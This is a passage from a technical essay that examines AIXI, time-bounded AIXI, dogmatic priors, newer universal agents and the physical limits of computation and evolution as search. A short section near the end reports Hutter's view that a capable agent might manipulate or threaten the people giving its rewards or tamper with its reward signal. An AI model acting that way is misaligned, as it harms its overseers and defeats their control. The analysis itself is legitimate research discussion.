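- Each Σ adds up the results for all possible percepts, because the agent cannot control what it receives.
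- Each max keeps the best action, on the assumption that the agent will also act as well as possible later.
- The argmax at the front returns the best action itself instead of its value. The agent performs it, receives a percept and repeats the calculation in the next cycle.

The agent explores when it has enough time left to benefit, without a separate rule for exploration. Suppose it faces two levers, the left of which always gives a reward of 1, and two programs fit its experience. In a 3-bit program the right lever gives nothing, and in a 5-bit program it gives 2. The programs have weights 1/8 and 1/32, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With one cycle left, the right lever gives 0.4 on average, so the agent pulls the left one. With m cycles left, staying with the left lever gives a total of m. Trying the right lever once shows which program is true, so the agent can then choose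 the better lever, for an average total of 0.8 × (m − 1) + 0.2 × 2m = 1.2m − 0.8. This exceeds m when at least five cycles remain.

### Two exponential costs

The sum over programs is infinite. Limiting it to programs of at most l bits leaves on the order of 2ˡ of them, the same exponential growth as in universal search. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of cycles the agent looks ahead. With A possible actions and E possible percepts in each cycle, the alternating max and Σ cover (A · E)ᵐ futures over m cycles. An agent with 4 actions and 10 percepts has 40 branches per cycle, which gives about 10¹⁶ futures for ten cycles and 10³² for twenty.

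A direct calculation repeats the sum over programs for every future, so the work is proportional to the number of programs times the number of futures. With programs of up to 100 bits and twenty cycles of 40 branches, this is about 2¹⁰⁰ × 2¹⁰⁶, or 206 doublings of the work needed to run one program once. The total depends heavily on the number of branches. Hutter suggests letting actions and percepts be any strings of 2¹⁶ symbols, to avoid tailoring the agent to a task. If the symbols are bits, looking ahead a single cycle then takes 131,072 doublings.

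The 2012 claim that an AIXI-like search grows faster than exponentially is therefore wrong for the lookahead too. It would be right for an agent that compared every complete policy, meaning every rule that fixes an action for each possible history. With two actions, two percepts and ten cycles, there are 2¹⁰²³ policies but only about a million futures. AIXI's formula avoids comparing all the policies because it computes the best action at each point separately, starting from the last cycle.

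### Computable only in the limit

No amount of hardware can run AIXI itself. Leike and Hutter prove this in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) by supposing that some program computes AIXI's actions. An environment could then run the same program, give no reward as long as the agent took the computed actions, and give full reward forever once it took any other action. Such an environment is a program, so the universal prior gives it some positive weight w. AIXI would learn that it received no reward for the computed actions, and its expected reward for continuing them would fall below w. But the expected reward for any other action would be at least w, so AIXI would not be choosing the best action, which contradicts its definition.

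Some uncomputable functions are limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter think that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because an ideal that no computer can approach is useless as a guide to practice. Hutter wrote in 2000 that AIXI is limit computable, but he and Leike later showed that the usual definition, with an unlimited future, is not, on at least some universal machines.

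One obstacle is that the agent can't apply a rule for breaking ties unless it knows that the actions' values are exactly equal, and increasingly close estimates never establish this. The other obstacle is that the usual definition of value counts only futures that go on for ever. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another brings a tiny reward and the environment continues without any further reward. An agent using this definition chooses the tiny reward, because the reward of 1 isn't counted.

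Leike and Hutter fix both problems. Their agent accepts any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best, and it counts every reward received before an environment ends. This approximately optimal version of AIXI is limit computable on every universal machine. Premise 2 of the 2012 argument, however, requires a fixed, finite amount of computation. The agent does not meet that requirement, because there is no general way to know when the guesses have reached their final value.

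### Time-bounded AIXI

Hutter proposed a time-bounded version of AIXI, called AIXItl, that runs in a fixed time. The basic idea is to run every program of up to l bits for t steps in each cycle and perform the best action that any of them outputs. Deciding which action is best is difficult because the true measure, expected reward under ξ, is uncomputable. Hutter reports that replacing ξ with a time-limited version fails for an agent that acts.

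He therefore has each candidate program output a rating along with its action. The rating is the program's estimate of the future reward it will collect. Without a check, the winner could be a useless program that always prints an enormous number. So the algorithm admits a program only with a proof that its rating never exceeds its true expected reward under ξ. Underrating is allowed. It then works as follows:

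1. Write out all strings of a chosen length b, and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for at most t steps. A program that has not finished gets a rating of 0.
4. Perform the action with the highest rating, receive the next percept and return to step 3.

Steps 1 and 2 happen once and take on the order of b² · 2ᵇ computation steps. Each cycle after that takes on the order of t · 2ˡ steps. The lookahead no longer appears in the formula because the candidates do their own planning within their t steps.

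With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, choosing a single action takes about 40 billion years, as long as universal search needed for a whole problem in the previous section's example. With proofs of 1,000 bits, the set-up adds about 10³⁰⁷ steps, and a program that acts intelligently in many environments is unlikely to have such a short proof. Hutter's search through proofs could remove the factor 2ˡ from each cycle, but it would add an even larger fixed computation time.

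Hutter describes the algorithm as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length. The theorem shows only that its rating is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof, so an excellent program without one is excluded at the start. A program that always acts well but rates itself at 0 easily gets its proof, because rewards can be defined so that they are never negative, but it then loses to any program with a higher rating. To win, a program has to act well and provably estimate how well it will do.

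Hutter expects a direct implementation to work in toy environments at best, and thinks that removing the factor 2ˡ without losing universality will almost certainly be very difficult. Practical relatives such as MC-AIXI-CTW are not universal, because they cover only a restricted set of environments. Hutter claims that the theory reduces AI to "(mere) computational questions". That would be a large step even with the amount of computation now required, but only if AIXI is the right thing to compute.

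### How much "optimal" means

In 2000, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be optimal, by analogy with Solomonoff's prediction. The analogy is imperfect because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, while an agent never sees what would have followed from the actions it did not take. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour accurately, but it may stay wrong about what would happen if it behaved differently.

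Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly this can turn out. They take any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever, and construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent departs from it, the agent enters what they call hell, where the reward is 0 forever. They then choose a universal machine on which this environment has a very short program, which gives what they call a dogmatic prior.

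Suppose total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the dogmatic prior gives about 99% of the weight to the hell environment and about 1% to the ordinary mixture of environments. Departing from the policy is then worth at most about 0.01, because it earns nothing in the hell environment and at most 1 in the others. If the agent expects more than that from following the policy, it follows it. As long as it does, the weights stay at 99% and 1%, because the hell environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same percepts for an agent that follows the policy.

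In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for every bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior will be right a third of the time, while tossing a coin would be right half the time. (An agent that cares only about its next reward does learn to predict well, because punishment in later cycles does not concern it.)

By the usual measure, the bad machine is not very different from an ordinary one: according to Leike and Hutter, it needs only about seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine in this example. Seven bits would raise the limit on mistakes by Solomonoff's method in a fully determined sequence by about seven, but they can lead AIXI to pull the wrong lever for its whole lifetime.

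The second negative result concerns Pareto optimality, which Hutter had proved for AIXI. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, even one that never does anything, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a second policy does better than the first in some environment, the two must choose different actions at some point. Some computable environment leads up to that point, then gives full reward forever after the first policy's action and none after the second's. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

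The other proposed meanings of "optimal" do not rescue AIXI either:

| Meaning of "optimal" | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | No other policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | True of every policy |
| Highest Legg-Hutter intelligence | The highest reward averaged over all environments, weighted by the universal prior | True of AIXI, but only if the score uses AIXI's own universal machine |
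| Strongly asymptotically optimal | The gap to the best possible future reward shrinks to zero | Impossible for any agent without randomness |
| Weakly asymptotically optimal | The gap shrinks to zero on average over time | False of AIXI, true of an agent with added exploration |

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that a machine with hell built into it is an unnatural choice, and the theorems do not show that AIXI would misbehave on an ordinary machine. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily universal machines imitate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Requiring a machine that is easy to describe on some reference machine only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine.

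The problem also depends on the environment allowing permanent mistakes. An agent of AIXI's type does eventually behave optimally if it can fully observe the environment's current state, every situation can be reached from every other, and its planning horizon keeps growing. But AIXI was appealing because it needed no such assumptions.

### Added exploration and newer universal agents

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, does this and is weakly asymptotically optimal for any choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is the right goal. To achieve it, BayesExp has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also satisfy the definition by falling into a trap where no action can improve its situation, because every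 action is then optimal.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, obtain a stronger guarantee from random exploration. Their agent, AIQI, uses its own history to predict how much reward will follow each available action, without modeling the environment or planning ahead. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except that with a small fixed probability it takes a random action instead. Kim and Lee prove that with suitable settings, AIQI's expected future reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible.

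The proof assumes that one of AIQI's hypotheses correctly describes the rewards AIQI will earn. This condition, called a grain of truth, is hard to meet because those rewards depend on AIQI's predictions, which depend on the hypotheses. A known solution uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that gives consistent answers about programs that themselves consult it. AIQI avoids the lookahead computation of (A · E)ᵐ, but it still has to weigh a very large class of predictors.

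Random exploration protects AIQI from the kind of dogmatic prior that keeps AIXI on one lever, but not from real traps. If a wrong action can end all reward at any time, an agent that keeps exploring at random will eventually take it, and the guarantee still holds because nothing better is possible afterwards. AIQI is also weaker than AIXI at learning from a history that another policy produced. AIXI can learn to act optimally from such a history whenever any agent can. AIQI may fail because it learns how much reward followed an action under the old policy, not how much it could get itself.

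AIXI also wrongly treats itself as separate from the world, and because it is uncomputable, none of the computable environments it considers can contain another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes embedded agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts, as parts of one universe. These agents use a reflective oracle so that agents of the same kind can predict one another consistently.

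This changes how the agents behave towards each other. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory recommends defecting, even though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and can therefore cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach a state in which each acts almost optimally given its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about untried actions, which was the difficulty with the dogmatic prior.

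AIXI can be defended more modestly as a standard of comparison, without the claim that it is the best agent. Leike and Hutter allow that it may still serve as a gold standard, relative to a chosen universal machine. Hutter proposed deriving specialised methods from AIXI by restricting the environments it considers. Statisticians similarly drew on Solomonoff's theory to derive the practical principle of minimum description length, which is to choose the model that gives the shortest description of the data. Using AIXI as a standard or a source of methods requires neither a proof that it is optimal nor a computer large enough to run it.

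### What more hardware would leave unsolved

Someone would have to choose AIXI's universal machine, and a larger computer does not help to correct a bad choice. With a dogmatic prior, more computation only brings time-bounded AIXI closer to an agent that obeys the dogma. The 2012 argument leaves out this choice because it rests on the assumption that the only thing missing is a large enough computer.

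The rewards present a similar problem. Hutter notes that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening the people who give it, and that AIXI might tamper with the reward signal directly. He thinks AIXI would probably resist tampering because it would be unlikely to help the agent survive in the long term, and he compares this to most people avoiding hard drugs. This is only a guess about which strategy yields the most reward. If an agent found a way to control the signal and still survive, the formula would favour that strategy.

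An agent that learns from experience must also keep running long enough to learn. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good, before it has had time to learn to recharge. He concludes that a robot in the real world cannot start from scratch and needs built-in abilities that keep it running while it learns. He concedes that these "may not be that rudimentary at all".

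## What compute growth buys when costs are exponential or faster

Premise 3 of the 2012 argument is that the computation available to people grows exponentially, and premise 4 is that this growth will last until it provides what the algorithm needs. We have fairly good figures for the growth, and physicists have estimated where it has to stop, so much of the dispute is a matter of arithmetic.

### How fast computation is growing

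The best-documented large computations are the training runs of AI models, which last weeks or months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page of running estimates from a non-profit research institute, reports that the computation used in the largest language-model training runs has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6).

The growth comes from better chips and bigger budgets. AI chips have delivered about 49% more computation per dollar each year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 1.49 by 3.5 gives about 5.2, which is consistent with the overall growth rate. Spending contributes much more than hardware. Epoch AI finds the same over a longer period, with training computation growing 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because companies spent more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter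 and Legg, 2026) multiplies 1.5 for hardware by 2.5 for investment to get about 4 a year over the last decade. Fourfold growth is a slightly cautious figure that makes the arithmetic easy.

Chip performance per dollar improves in jumps. Epoch AI found that it rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use manufacturers' listed peak speeds, which real programs don't reach.

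The largest training run in Epoch AI's published summary is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Larger runs have probably taken place since, but there is little public data on the leading companies' models after early 2025. This uncertainty hardly matters for a blind search, because a run ten times as large would add just over three bits.

### About two bits a year

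A blind search through all strings of n bits takes 2ⁿ trials. Suppose, generously, that a single operation is enough to try one string. (AI chips are built for multiplying tables of numbers, and would do much worse than this on arbitrary programs.) A budget of C operations then covers strings of up to log₂ C bits. If the budget grows by a factor g each year, it is C × gᵗ after t years, and

log₂(C × gᵗ) = log₂ C + t · log₂ g.

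The search therefore gains log₂ g bits a year, which is 2 bits at fourfold growth. The same formula turns the other growth rates into bits:

| What is growing | Factor per year | Bits of blind search per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest language-model runs, since 2020 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Computation in training runs, since 2010 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Cost of training | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 0.6 |

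Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, a total factor of about 37 billion. Each extra bit doubles the work of a blind search, so the same budget can now search strings only about 35 bits longer, or a little over four characters of text.

Adding an nth item to a search through every order of the items multiplies the work by n, so it takes log n / log g years if computing power grows by a factor of g each year. With 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the search can cover 26 items, since 26! is about 4 × 10²⁶. At fourfold growth a year, the twenty-seventh item takes another 2.4 years. The wait grows only as log n, so the eighty-first item would take 3.2 years. Searching every order of a thousand items needs about 8,530 doublings, compared with 1,000 for searching every string of a thousand bits, but both are far out of reach.

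Some computational costs rise so steeply that even exponential growth in computer power helps very little. An agent with two actions and two possible percepts has 2⁶³ complete policies for a life of six cycles, 2¹²⁷ for seven and 2²⁵⁵ for eight. Today's largest run would be enough to compare all the policies for six cycles. Comparing those for seven would take 19 years of fourfold annual growth, and eight would take another 64 years.

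### Money, chips and power

Most of the two bits a year comes from spending, and spending has the nearest limit. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that investment in AI chips and data centres would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Spending all of world output on AI would raise its budget about a hundredfold, which would add less than seven bits. The finances of the largest spenders are already stretched. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

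A leading developer can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Once a developer can't increase its share any further, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its investment every year, even after allowing for better chips. Epoch's newsletter concludes that the growth is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon", for instance because AI greatly speeds up the economy. It doesn't predict a sudden stop, because even a constant budget would add more and better chips every year.

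Growth from longer training may also end soon. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs, and expects growth to slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't compensate with more chips. The supply of chips is also limited. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were the fast memory beside the processor and the advanced packaging that joins the two, rather than the processors themselves.

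Electricity also takes time to arrange. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) traces OpenAI's growth from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, while its computing power rose about 17-fold, or four bits. In one projection, Epoch AI assumes that each further tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds a year to its construction time. In 2024, it calculated that the campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts then under discussion for 2030 would support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations. A blind search with that budget could cover 93 to 97 bits, compared with 88 bits for Grok 4's budget.

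Pooling all the world's AI chips would not raise the number of bits much. Epoch estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 by the end of 2025. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so all of these chips running at full speed for a year would perform about 6 × 10²⁹. That is over a thousand times the computation used to train Grok 4, and it reaches 98 bits.

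### Limits set by physics

Even if engineers get round limits on money and electricity, physics limits how fast a computer can run, however it is built. To perform an operation, a system has to change to a clearly distinguishable state, and in quantum mechanics its energy limits how fast it can do so. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

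Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this to a one-kilogram computer. Its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy (mc²), so it can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing that energy among more processors would not raise the total, because each would run more slowly. Lloyd stresses that computers may never get near this speed. Nearly all of an ordinary laptop's energy is in the mass of its parts, and almost none of that is used to compute. Processors may still reach physical limits sooner than the size of the number suggests. Physics Today reported an estimate by Levitin that they would reach the quantum speed limit in 75 to 80 years if Moore's law held.

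Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* extends the calculation to the region from which light has had time to reach us. Matter there has an average density of about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre. Converted to energy, it could support around 10¹⁰² operations a second, and the universe has existed for about 10¹⁰ years, or a few times 10¹⁷ seconds. Ignoring factors smaller than about ten, Lloyd concludes that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations in its history.

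This limit applies to the past, whereas premise 4 is about the future. *Universal Limits on Computation*, by the cosmologists Krauss and Starkman, gives a limit for the future. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant matter is moving permanently out of reach. Krauss and Starkman imagine a civilisation that sends self-copying machines in every direction at nearly the speed of light, to turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Even this would collect only about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. An accelerating universe also has a lowest possible temperature, around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, and processing a bit at a given temperature takes a minimum amount of energy. Dividing the energy collected by the minimum needed per bit at that temperature gives at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits processed over the entire future.

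The second bound agrees with Lloyd's number but is less secure, because the minimum energy per bit applies only to erasing information, as Lloyd explains in his work on the one-kilogram computer. A machine that never erased anything could in principle reuse its energy and exceed the bound, though it would also have to avoid errors, since correcting them requires erasure. Even then, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials would take some 10¹⁹² years, because the Margolus–Levitin theorem limits a machine with 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules to about 2 × 10¹⁰¹ operations a second.

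The table gives the largest search that each compute budget could complete. The last column shows how long it would take to reach that budget from 5 × 10²⁶ operations if compute grew fourfold each year.

| Budget | Operations | Largest n for 2ⁿ | Largest n for n! | Years of fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 88 | 26 | 0 |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025, for a year | 6 × 10²⁹ | 98 | 28 | 5 |
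| One kilogram at the quantum limit, for a year | 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ | 193 | 46 | 52 |
| The mass of the Earth at the quantum limit, for a year | 10⁸³ | 275 | 60 | 94 |
| The visible universe over its whole history | 10¹²⁰ | 398 | 80 | 155 |

At the present rate of growth, we would thus need a computer more powerful than one made of the whole Earth and running at the quantum limit before the end of the next century. Krauss and Starkman estimate a longer limit of at most 600 years for Moore's law. Their figure matches 399 doublings of 18 months each, counted from a single bit. About 310 of those doublings remain after Grok 4's run, and they would take 465 years at that slower pace.

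### The 2012 argument in numbers

Suppose the program in premise 1 is 1,000 bits (125 characters) long, and a single step is enough to run it and recognise that it works. A blind search for it takes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, about 10³⁰¹. The largest published run covers almost 89 bits. If growth in computer power adds two bits a year, the remaining 911 would take about 456 years. But growth would reach Lloyd's bound after about 155 years, leaving 601 bits uncovered. Premise 4 is therefore false for this program, and the conclusion fails.

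The growth rate does not change this result. The program is 911 bits away and the ceiling is 310 bits away, so compute growing at any steady rate reaches the ceiling about a third of the way to the program. At fivefold growth a year, reaching the ceiling would take 133 years and reaching the program would take 392. Genewein and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI could speed up its own development enough to make growth faster than exponential. Compute would then reach the ceiling sooner, but the ceiling would not rise.

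For shorter programs, the optimist has a real case. The difficulty of the search depends on Levin's Kt, the sum of a program's length and the base-2 logarithm of its running time. In the earlier example, finding a solver with a sum of 120 would take an exascale computer about 40 billion years. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a single training run would have enough compute for that search in about 16 years. With a constant budget and only the chips improving, that point would be about 54 years away, which is still consistent with the claim that it is only a matter of time.

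So the argument holds where the sum is below about 88, because existing computers can already do the search. From there to roughly 100, it depends on whether companies find the money and power. Between 100 and 398, physics does not rule out the search, though the upper part of that range would require turning whole planets into processors. The argument is wrong where the sum is above 398.

Nobody knows where general intelligence falls in this range, because nobody has found its shortest program or proved how long that program must be. The 398-bit limit is just under 50 characters, and it assumes that each program can be tested in one step, but telling whether a program behaves intelligently takes many steps. If testing each candidate took as much computation as training Grok 4, all the computation in the history of the universe would be enough to test programs of up to 309 bits, or 38 characters.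 A test with that much computation could include short programs that learn for a long time before they are judged, which are the most plausible short candidates.

Time-bounded AIXI, the commenter's example, does worse. With 10¹²⁰ operations, its set-up could check proofs of at most about 381 bits, so it would succeed only if some intelligent program had a proof that short. AIXI's lookahead is even less feasible, since one cycle with the actions and percepts Hutter suggested would take 131,072 doublings of computing power. Premise 7, that a reasonable algorithm of this type needs more computation than the visible universe can supply, is therefore very probably true of the algorithms as Hutter described them, but it isn't a theorem about every search for intelligence.

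### A fixed cost and a finite ceiling

The commenter was right that the gap for a fixed task can only narrow, and it would eventually close if the supply of computation could grow without limit. If the supply is limited, the gap can narrow every year without ever closing, as with the 1,000-bit program.

Steady improvement without exponential growth would not be enough in practice either. If the yearly budget rose by 5 × 10²⁶ operations each year, it would take about 2.7 billion years for a single year's budget to cover the search with a sum of 120.

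Stopping a search and resuming it on the next year's hardware, instead of fitting it into one training run, helps very little while computation grows quickly. At fourfold annual growth, all the earlier years together provide only a third as much computation as the current one, so saving the results of every past year extends the search by less than half a bit.

### Quantum search

A quantum computer can search faster than by trying candidates one at a time. In 1996, Lov Grover found a method that locates the one right answer among N candidates in about 0.8 × √N rounds. It starts by giving every candidate the same amplitude, 1/√N (an amplitude is a number whose square is the probability of seeing that candidate when measured). Each round reverses the sign of the right answer's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average, which at first adds about 2/√N to the right one. After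 the last round, a measurement almost certainly gives the right answer. Among a million candidates, this takes about 800 rounds, while an ordinary search needs half a million trials on average.

The square root of 2ⁿ is 2^(n/2), so Grover's method halves the exponent. The same number of operations therefore covers strings twice as long, and growth in computing power adds four bits a year instead of two. For the 1,000-bit program, the work falls from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to about 2⁵⁰⁰, and the wait falls from 456 years to about 206, which is still later than year 155. With 10¹²⁰ operations, the method covers strings of up to 797 bits.

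Nobody can apply this speedup again to get from 2⁵⁰⁰ to 2²⁵⁰, because mathematicians have proved that a quantum method that can only test candidates needs at least about √N rounds. Even the limit of 797 bits is optimistic. A search that used the whole universe would have to run on many machines at once, and splitting a quantum search among machines increases the total work. A million quantum computers finish only a thousand times sooner than one, so together they do a thousand times as much work. Each round must also run the candidate programs inside the quantum computer, with enough error correction to keep the mixture intact.

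Quantum computers could in theory change the verdict between 398 and 797 bits by moving the boundary from about 50 characters to about 100.

### Whose thousand bits?

The figure of 1,000 bits is somewhat arbitrary, because program length depends on the programming language. It is the length of a 125-character program at eight bits per character, but an ordinary keyboard has only about 96 printable characters. Encoding only those would take 6.6 bits per character, or 823 bits in all. That would shorten the wait by 89 years, but the program would still be well above the ceiling.

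A language can do much better than this by giving short names to useful operations. In the extreme case, the whole program has a one-bit name and the search ends at once, but the language's designer already knew the program. To shorten a 1,000-bit program to 398 bits, the designer has to build 602 bits of information about it into the language. Choosing such a language without that information would be as hard as the part of the search it saves. Real programming languages provide a good deal of this kind of help, because their designers chose operations that people had found useful.

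The search also gets easier if many programs would work, which was part of Legg's point about more powerful computers. If a million different 1,000-bit strings work, a blind search needs about a millionth of the trials it would need if only one did, which shrinks the task by about 20 bits. The difficulty of a blind search therefore depends on the share of strings that work, whatever their length. A search for a 1,000-bit program in which 602 of the bits could take any value would be just within Lloyd's bound. Nobody knows this share for general intelligence in any ordinary programming language, and the length of one working program gives only a lower limit for it.

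## Evolution as evidence about the cost of the search

Natural selection is a search that has already produced general intelligence. It began with animals that had a few nerve cells and eventually produced people, using the resources of a single planet. An estimate of the computation this took would give premise 2 of the 2012 argument a candidate upper limit without the factor 2ˡ.

### Counting the operations

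The best-known estimate is that of Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra asks how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and compares the answer with several biological quantities, which she calls anchors. Her evolution anchor is all the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. It is the product of two numbers:

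- **Time.** Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
- **Computation per second.** About 10²¹ nematodes (tiny worms) are alive at any moment, and Cotra assumes that each performs 10,000 operations a second, which makes 10²⁵. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ operations each would add slightly less than that, and for most of the period there were no people.

The total is 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra's distribution around this figure has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and leans towards smaller amounts. She gives a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor is too low, and thinks someone could defend 25% but not 50%.

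Two other calculations give some idea of how far off her estimate might be. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) put the number of insect neurons alive at a time at 10²⁴, and raised it to 10²⁵ to allow for all other animals. Simulating a billion years of these neurons' evolution in one year would take a computer that performs 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron has to be. That is 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total, although the inputs they list seem to give a low end a thousand times higher.

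*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) bases its estimate on sunlight instead. If all the solar energy reaching the Earth had powered computation as efficiently as the human brain does, it would have supported about 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations. Only a tiny part of that energy ever reaches a nervous system, so Cotra's figure is probably too high as a count of the operations brains performed, but an overestimate is safer than an underestimate when the figure is used as an upper limit.

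### Why the search cannot have been blind

The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, which makes six billion bits at two bits per letter. Trying every string of that length would take 2^(6,000,000,000) trials, a number with about 1.8 billion digits. Cotra's total has 42 digits. If every operation in it had tested a complete genome, evolution could have tried every sequence of 68 letters.

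Counting creatures instead of operations gives much the same answer. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. At one trial per creature, that is enough to try every sequence of 50 to 66 letters. Baum used the estimate to argue that evolution could not have relied on brute force.

The comparison is a little unfair to blind search, because many letters could be different without doing any harm. But even if only one letter in a million had to be right, a blind search for those 3,000 letters would take about 10¹⁸⁰⁰ trials.

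Evolution needed so few trials because it builds on partial success. An animal that sees slightly better than its neighbours leaves more offspring, and the next improvement starts from there. The 1,000-bit program was far out of reach of any blind search, but if each correct bit raises the program's score, a searcher can flip one bit at a time, keep the flips that help, and finish in 1,000 trials. If the bits instead come in fifty known groups of 20, and the score rises only when a whole group is right, the search takes at most 50 × 2²⁰ trials, or about 52 million. With five groups of 200 bits, it takes up to 5 × 2²⁰⁰ trials, or about 8 × 10⁶⁰, which is more than the number of creatures that have ever lived.

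So the computation needed for the search still grows exponentially with the size of the largest jump that brings no reward along the way, but it depends very little on the length of the finished program. Evolution's success is evidence that there is a route from worm to human made up mostly of small jumps.

Cotra's genome anchor uses the same contrast. Evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, which is a far smaller space than that of all possible large brains. She therefore imagines a system that runs at 10¹⁶ operations a second, about ten times her estimate for the brain, but has only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10⁸. A trial has to last years, since it takes about that long to see whether an animal learns well. With one five-year trial for each adjustable number, the total is

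10¹⁶ × (1.6 × 10⁸ seconds) × (7.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 10³³ operations,

which matches her median for this anchor. The length of the genome appears here as a factor, where a blind search would have it as an exponent. Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only 10%. The neural networks of 2020 performed 1 to 100 operations per adjustable number at each step, against millions in this design, and nobody knew how to build such a thing. She also had a test case. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's, so by the same reasoning a mouse-sized system that learns a new video game in an hour should have cost about $2 million to train in 2020, and nobody had one.

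### Luck that observers cannot see

All of this assumes that evolution on Earth was a typical search. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we would find that intelligence had evolved here however rarely it evolves elsewhere. Suppose it arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Every civilisation that wonders about its origins still lives on a planet where intelligence arose, so we can't infer from our own existence whether evolution usually produces intelligence or almost never does. If it almost never does, engineers who rerun evolution would have to simulate a vast number of planets.

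The visible universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations. At 10⁴¹ operations per planet, the upper limit is physically meaningful only if the odds of success were better than about one in 10⁷⁹. How much luck we should suspect depends partly on how to reason from one's own existence, which is disputed.

The self-indication assumption holds that your existence favours theories on which there are many observers like you. If intelligence evolves easily, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations like ours as there are if it evolves with difficulty, so the assumption favours easy evolution so strongly that almost no evidence could overturn it. Shulman and Bostrom admit that some people will dislike drawing so strong a conclusion from so little. The assumption also makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, provided one gave that idea any probability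 to begin with.

Under the rival view, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from all observers. Every observer comes from a planet where evolution succeeded in producing intelligence, so this assumption doesn't favor the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. Testing that hypothesis requires evidence that the selection effect doesn't influence.

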